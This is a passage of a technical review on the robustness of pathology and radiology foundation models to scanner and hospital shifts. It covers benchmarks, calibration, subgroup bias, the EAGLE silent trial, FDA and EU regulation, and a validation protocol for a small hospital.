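A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the hospital each patch came from could be predicted from the features of 20 encoders with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

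PathoROB uses a different robustness index, SO/(SO + OS), where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. A perfect score is 1. Ebbert and Della Corte cite scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the size of the training set.

That correlation is the best evidence that more pre-training data makes a model more reliable. But the 20 encoders also differ in their networks, methods and source hospitals, any of which could explain the correlation. Phikon-v2 was trained on more than ten times as many patches as Phikon but has a lower index. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many slides as Virchow and has a higher index, but its developers also changed the training method and added several magnifications. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared 14 encoders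 in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* and concluded that robustness to the scanner is not a simple function of training data, model size or how new the model is. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies that found strong centre and scanner signals regardless of the scale of training.

A trend among encoders trained on tens of thousands of slides or more may not hold for encoders trained on a few hundred scans. To test the effect of dataset size directly, researchers could pre-train one network on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 slides for the same number of updates, then test each version at outside hospitals. Krones's chest X-ray experiments come closest to this, but their comparison at outside hospitals varied the kind of pre-training images, not the number.

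A small collection may still cause problems. If all its scans come from one machine, the encoder isn't trained on the differences between machines that it would have to ignore elsewhere. If different patients are scanned on different machines, as when people too ill to walk are X-rayed with a portable unit, a classifier may use the machine as a sign of disease.

### Accuracy on a new scanner

Ordinary cross-validation mixes slides from every source, so the test slides resemble the training slides. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) compared this method with tests on slides from a centre or scanner not used in training. They froze ten encoders and trained a small classifier on top of each.

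Telling tumours from benign tissue on colorectal slides was so easy that no encoder's AUC fell by more than 0.01. Sorting breast tissue into four classes was harder. F1 fell by 7 to 14 points at an unseen centre and by 14 to 20 on an unseen scanner, while the AUC fell by less than 0.04. The most worrying error was classifying non-invasive tissue as invasive, which could change a patient's treatment. The table shows how often the encoders with the highest and lowest F1 on unseen sources made this error.

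| Encoder | Mixed sources | Unseen centre | Unseen scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 14.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 3.9% | 24.4% | 30.4% |

The fall in F1 on unseen scanners is probably somewhat exaggerated. One of the seven scanners had no invasive patches. If the F1 for that missing class was counted as zero, the average would drop by about three points without any error by the model.

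A new patient can reduce accuracy as much as a new scanner can. Ebbert and Della Corte used seven encoders to grade prostate cancer patches from nine patients. A nearest-neighbour vote scored 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% on a new patient's slide. Always choosing the most common grade would score about 46% on the new slides, and six of the seven encoders beat that by no more than six points. The seventh, HistoEncoder, was pre-trained only on prostate tissue. It did best on new patients even though its features were also the most accurate at identifying which slide a patch came from, so a strong slide signature doesn't always mean poor generalisation. Nine patients are too few to rank the encoders reliably.

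Radiology models can perform worse on images from a scanner they weren't trained on, and the size of the drop depends on the type of scan. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a change of scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings. The drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, reports that even the best encoders lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a small number of externally stained slides to the classifier's training set substantially reduced this loss.

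Another approach is to fine-tune the encoder. SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), uses a public collection of the same tissue prepared with 13 stains and imaged on seven scanners. It trains the encoder to give similar representations to two patches that show the same spot under different conditions, and different representations to 899 patches from other spots. The candidates for each match all share one scanner and stain, so recognising either doesn't help identify the right one.

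SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven encoders tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Phikon-v2 gained the most, rising from 0.470 to 0.836. The experiment also used PathoROB to choose which version of each encoder to keep, so the gains may be slightly optimistic. However, the average AUC on 38 separate classification tasks also rose for every encoder. Each training step needs 1,800 images, far more than a clinic's graphics card holds, but a clinic could download the adapted weights, which are available for some of the encoders.

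### Probabilities that depend on the scanner

If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the disease. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every patient's predicted log-odds by 0.5, the order and the AUC stay the same, but a predicted risk of 10% becomes 15% and one of 20% becomes 29%. A clinic that refers everyone above 25% would then refer some patients it would have sent home after a scan on the old machine.

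Thiringer and colleagues isolated this effect by scanning 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient, on five scanners. They trained classifiers for tumour grade and three routine biomarkers on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, and applied them to all five sets of images. The AUC stayed largely similar, but the predicted probabilities shifted systematically with the scanner. None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust. Encoders trained on images with captions seemed more robust than the others, but they were not among the best at the prediction tasks.

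Models with high AUCs are not necessarily the most robust. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* covers 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. Their AUC correlated only weakly (−0.28) with the measure of robustness to simulated staining changes. Making an encoder more robust may not make its predicted probabilities more reliable, since SPECTRA worsened calibration for several encoders.

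The reliability of a model's alarms also depends on the proportion of patients who are sick. Suppose a model finds 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a study where half the patients are sick, 90% of its alarms are correct, but in a clinic where 5% are sick, only 32% are. Small studies often include extra sick patients to have enough of them, so their models will overstate the risk in routine use.

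A hospital can correct this by fitting two numbers, a and b, to its own labelled patients:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

Fitting two numbers takes far fewer patients than retraining does, but each scanner may need its own pair.

### Patient subgroups and rare diseases

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined a proprietary encoder pre-trained on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. The X-ray stage was supervised, using disease labels taken from radiology reports. They compared the encoder with an ordinary network that started from weights learned from photographs and then trained on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They tested both on other CheXpert patients, resampled to correct for differences in age and disease rates between groups.

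In the encoder's main directions of variation, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed significant differences, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary network. The classifiers built on the encoder also had larger gaps in performance, measured as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average across groups, performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women in recognising X-rays with no finding, and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients in detecting fluid around the lungs.

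The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the encoder's weights are not public and had to stay frozen, while the ordinary network's weights were all trained on CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues themselves argue that a frozen encoder is more likely to pass on its biases. Such bias can also arise without a large pre-trained encoder. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an ordinary supervised network performed better on men's X-rays than on women's in all three public collections tested. Neither study varied the amount of pre-training data.

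A small hospital probably couldn't detect such gaps in sensitivity between groups of its own patients. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% in one group from 80% in another takes about 200 patients with the disease per group, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs about 2,000 patients.

Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. If a model finds nine of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. Methods such as IConE may improve performance on rare classes, but the hospital would still need enough cases to verify the improvement. Rarity isn't always the main problem. In the breast tissue tests, dead tissue was the rarest class, yet its F1 fell much less on unseen sources than the F1 for non-invasive tissue, which is easily confused with invasive tissue.

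If a scan shows a disease that was absent from the training data, the system should flag it as unfamiliar. Bundele and colleagues' distance test separated whole types of image, which is much easier than detecting an unseen disease. Robustness may also conflict with this goal, because an encoder adapted to ignore the scanner will probably be worse at detecting a new one.

### Evidence from systems in use

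Little of the evidence is prospective. The most thorough test is of EAGLE, which predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation, which affects the drug the patient should receive first. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*) built EAGLE from Prov-GigaPath, a self-supervised encoder pre-trained on about 170,000 slides. They fine-tuned it on 5,174 labelled slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

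| Test | Slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, held-out slides | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, Philips scanner | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, Aperio scanner | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, Pramana scanner | 259 | 0.884 |
| Gothenburg, Sweden | 95 | 0.772 |
| Munich, Germany | 76 | 0.808 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | 519 | 0.860 |
| Memorial Sloan Kettering, silent trial | 197 | 0.890 |

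Campanella and colleagues report an overall external AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides, but this total counts the Mount Sinai slides once for each scanner. Only 984 slides are distinct, and just 171 come from the two European hospitals, where EAGLE did worst. As in the results of Thiringer and colleagues, the AUCs for the three Mount Sinai scanners are almost equal, but the scores that different scanners gave the same slides had correlations of only 0.83 to 0.94.

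During the four-month silent trial in 2024, EAGLE scored new cases as they arrived, without influencing treatment. In the planned procedure, a very low score rules out a mutation, a very high score counts as positive, and anything in between goes to the usual rapid laboratory test. The researchers had used earlier cases to choose three pairs of thresholds. Depending on the pair, the procedure would have avoided 18% to 43% of the rapid tests. Between 96% and 97% of its negative results were correct, compared with 95% for the rapid test in earlier years.

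The trial included only samples from the original tumour site. On held-out slides, the AUC had been 0.90 for these samples and 0.75 for metastatic samples. Some of the other false alarms came from tumours with a related mutation in a different gene, and some missed cases came from samples that were mostly blood.

The silent trial took place at the hospital that supplied the training slides, so it didn't test the thresholds elsewhere. The strictest pair was 0.004 and 0.999, and even a small shift in scores on another scanner could change which patients skip the rapid test. Because the trial didn't affect care, it can't show whether patients benefit. Campanella and colleagues say that showing a benefit requires a trial in which the predictions guide treatment.

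Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. According to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, regulators in the US and EU have approved more than 100 AI tools that predict a label directly from a slide, but approval doesn't show how well a tool works after launch. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review from October 2026, concludes that support for large pathology encoders comes mainly from retrospective data, with limited evidence of clinical usefulness. EAGLE provides no evidence about pre-training on small datasets, since its encoder was trained on a very large one.

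### What regulators ask

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators set out principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data. When a product is meant for other hospitals, a test set from the developer's own hospital rarely represents the intended patients.

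Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer with an authorised plan can update a device without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan contains the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding. Continuing a product's self-supervised pre-training on newer scans would be a change to the device, so the plan would have to specify the data and tests in advance.

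In the European Union, software that supports a diagnosis is normally a medical device, and most such software needs assessment by an independent body before sale. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own use without that assessment. The hospital must still meet the regulation's safety requirements and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

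The EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems, including sufficiently representative data, human oversight and appropriate accuracy and robustness. AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The obligations do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The 2028 date applies to products under section A of the Act's Annex I, which includes medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

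The arrangement may change again under a European Commission proposal from December 2025, which would make the medical device rules the main framework for AI in these products.

### A hospital with 300 unlabelled and 100 labelled scans

Suppose a hospital has MRI scans from 400 patients and labels for 100 of them, of whom 30 have the disease. Before training a model, the team should write down which decision it will inform and the worst performance they would accept, for example detecting the disease in 90% of sick patients and correctly ruling it out in 60% of healthy ones. The team should also ask other hospitals for labelled scans. If none can provide them, the team can do research but has no sound basis for using the model on patients.

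The team divides the labelled patients into five groups of 20, with six sick patients in each, and tests on one group at a time after training on the other four. All of a patient's scans go into the same group. Ebbert and Della Corte cite work in which mixing a patient's images across training and validation inflated results by up to 41%. Self-supervised pre-training uses only the 300 unlabelled scans, so one pre-trained encoder can be used in all five rounds without having been trained on any test patient.

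The simplest baseline predicts the disease from age, sex and the scanner used, without any images. If the image models do no better, they may have learned little beyond the mix of patients on each scanner, and the project should stop until the team has better data. The next baselines are a linear classifier on frozen features from a general encoder, the same classifier on features from a medical encoder if a suitable one exists, and a model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the labels. The team should choose each method's settings using only the training groups.

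It is worth continuing self-supervised pre-training on the 300 scans, starting from downloaded weights, only after that. At a batch size of 8, 100 epochs take 3,800 updates. The team should also check whether a classifier can identify the scanner from the pre-trained model's representations. If it can, and more of the sick patients were scanned on one scanner, the team needs to measure accuracy separately for each scanner.

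Repeating the procedure with five random divisions and three training seeds gives 75 trained models per method. The repeats show how much the results depend on chance in training and splitting, but they reuse the same 100 patients. With 30 sick and 70 healthy patients, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of about ±0.09. A gain of 0.02 from pre-training is too small to establish, so the team should keep the simpler model unless pre-training scores higher in nearly every division. If even the best model falls well short of the agreed minimum, the team should stop, because models usually perform worse on outside scans.

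For external validation, the team fixes the weights, image processing and threshold, then runs the model once on the other hospitals' scans. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 sick patients, more than four times as many as the home hospital has labelled. The team should report each hospital separately, since EAGLE's results in Gothenburg and Munich were weaker than its average. If the model fails at one hospital, the team can recalibrate it or add some of that hospital's scans to the training set, but must then use patients from a different hospital for the next test.

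The next step is a silent trial, in which the model scores new patients at the home hospital, with the threshold fixed beforehand, and the staff treating them don't see the results. The trial's length depends on how many patients have the disease. If 20 suitable scans arrive each week and 5% show the disease, collecting 100 cases takes about two years. For a much rarer disease, the trial might never finish, and the model should not replace an existing test. If the silent trial succeeds, a second trial can test whether doctors make better decisions when they see the predictions.

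Once the model is in use, the team can track the proportion of each scanner's scans that the model flags. If it normally flags 30 of 200 scans a month, the standard deviation from chance is about five, so fewer than 15 or more than 45 should prompt an investigation. The team can do this check before final diagnoses arrive. After each software update, the team should also rerun a fixed set of old scans, because any change in their scores must come from the software. As diagnoses come in, the team can check sensitivity and calibration by sex and by scanner, although with few cases in each group it will detect only large failures.

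The team should switch the model off if it can't explain an alarm, or if sensitivity is clearly below the agreed minimum. After a scanner is replaced, the model should run silently until the team has recalibrated it. A retrained model is a new model, so it needs external validation again before it returns to use.
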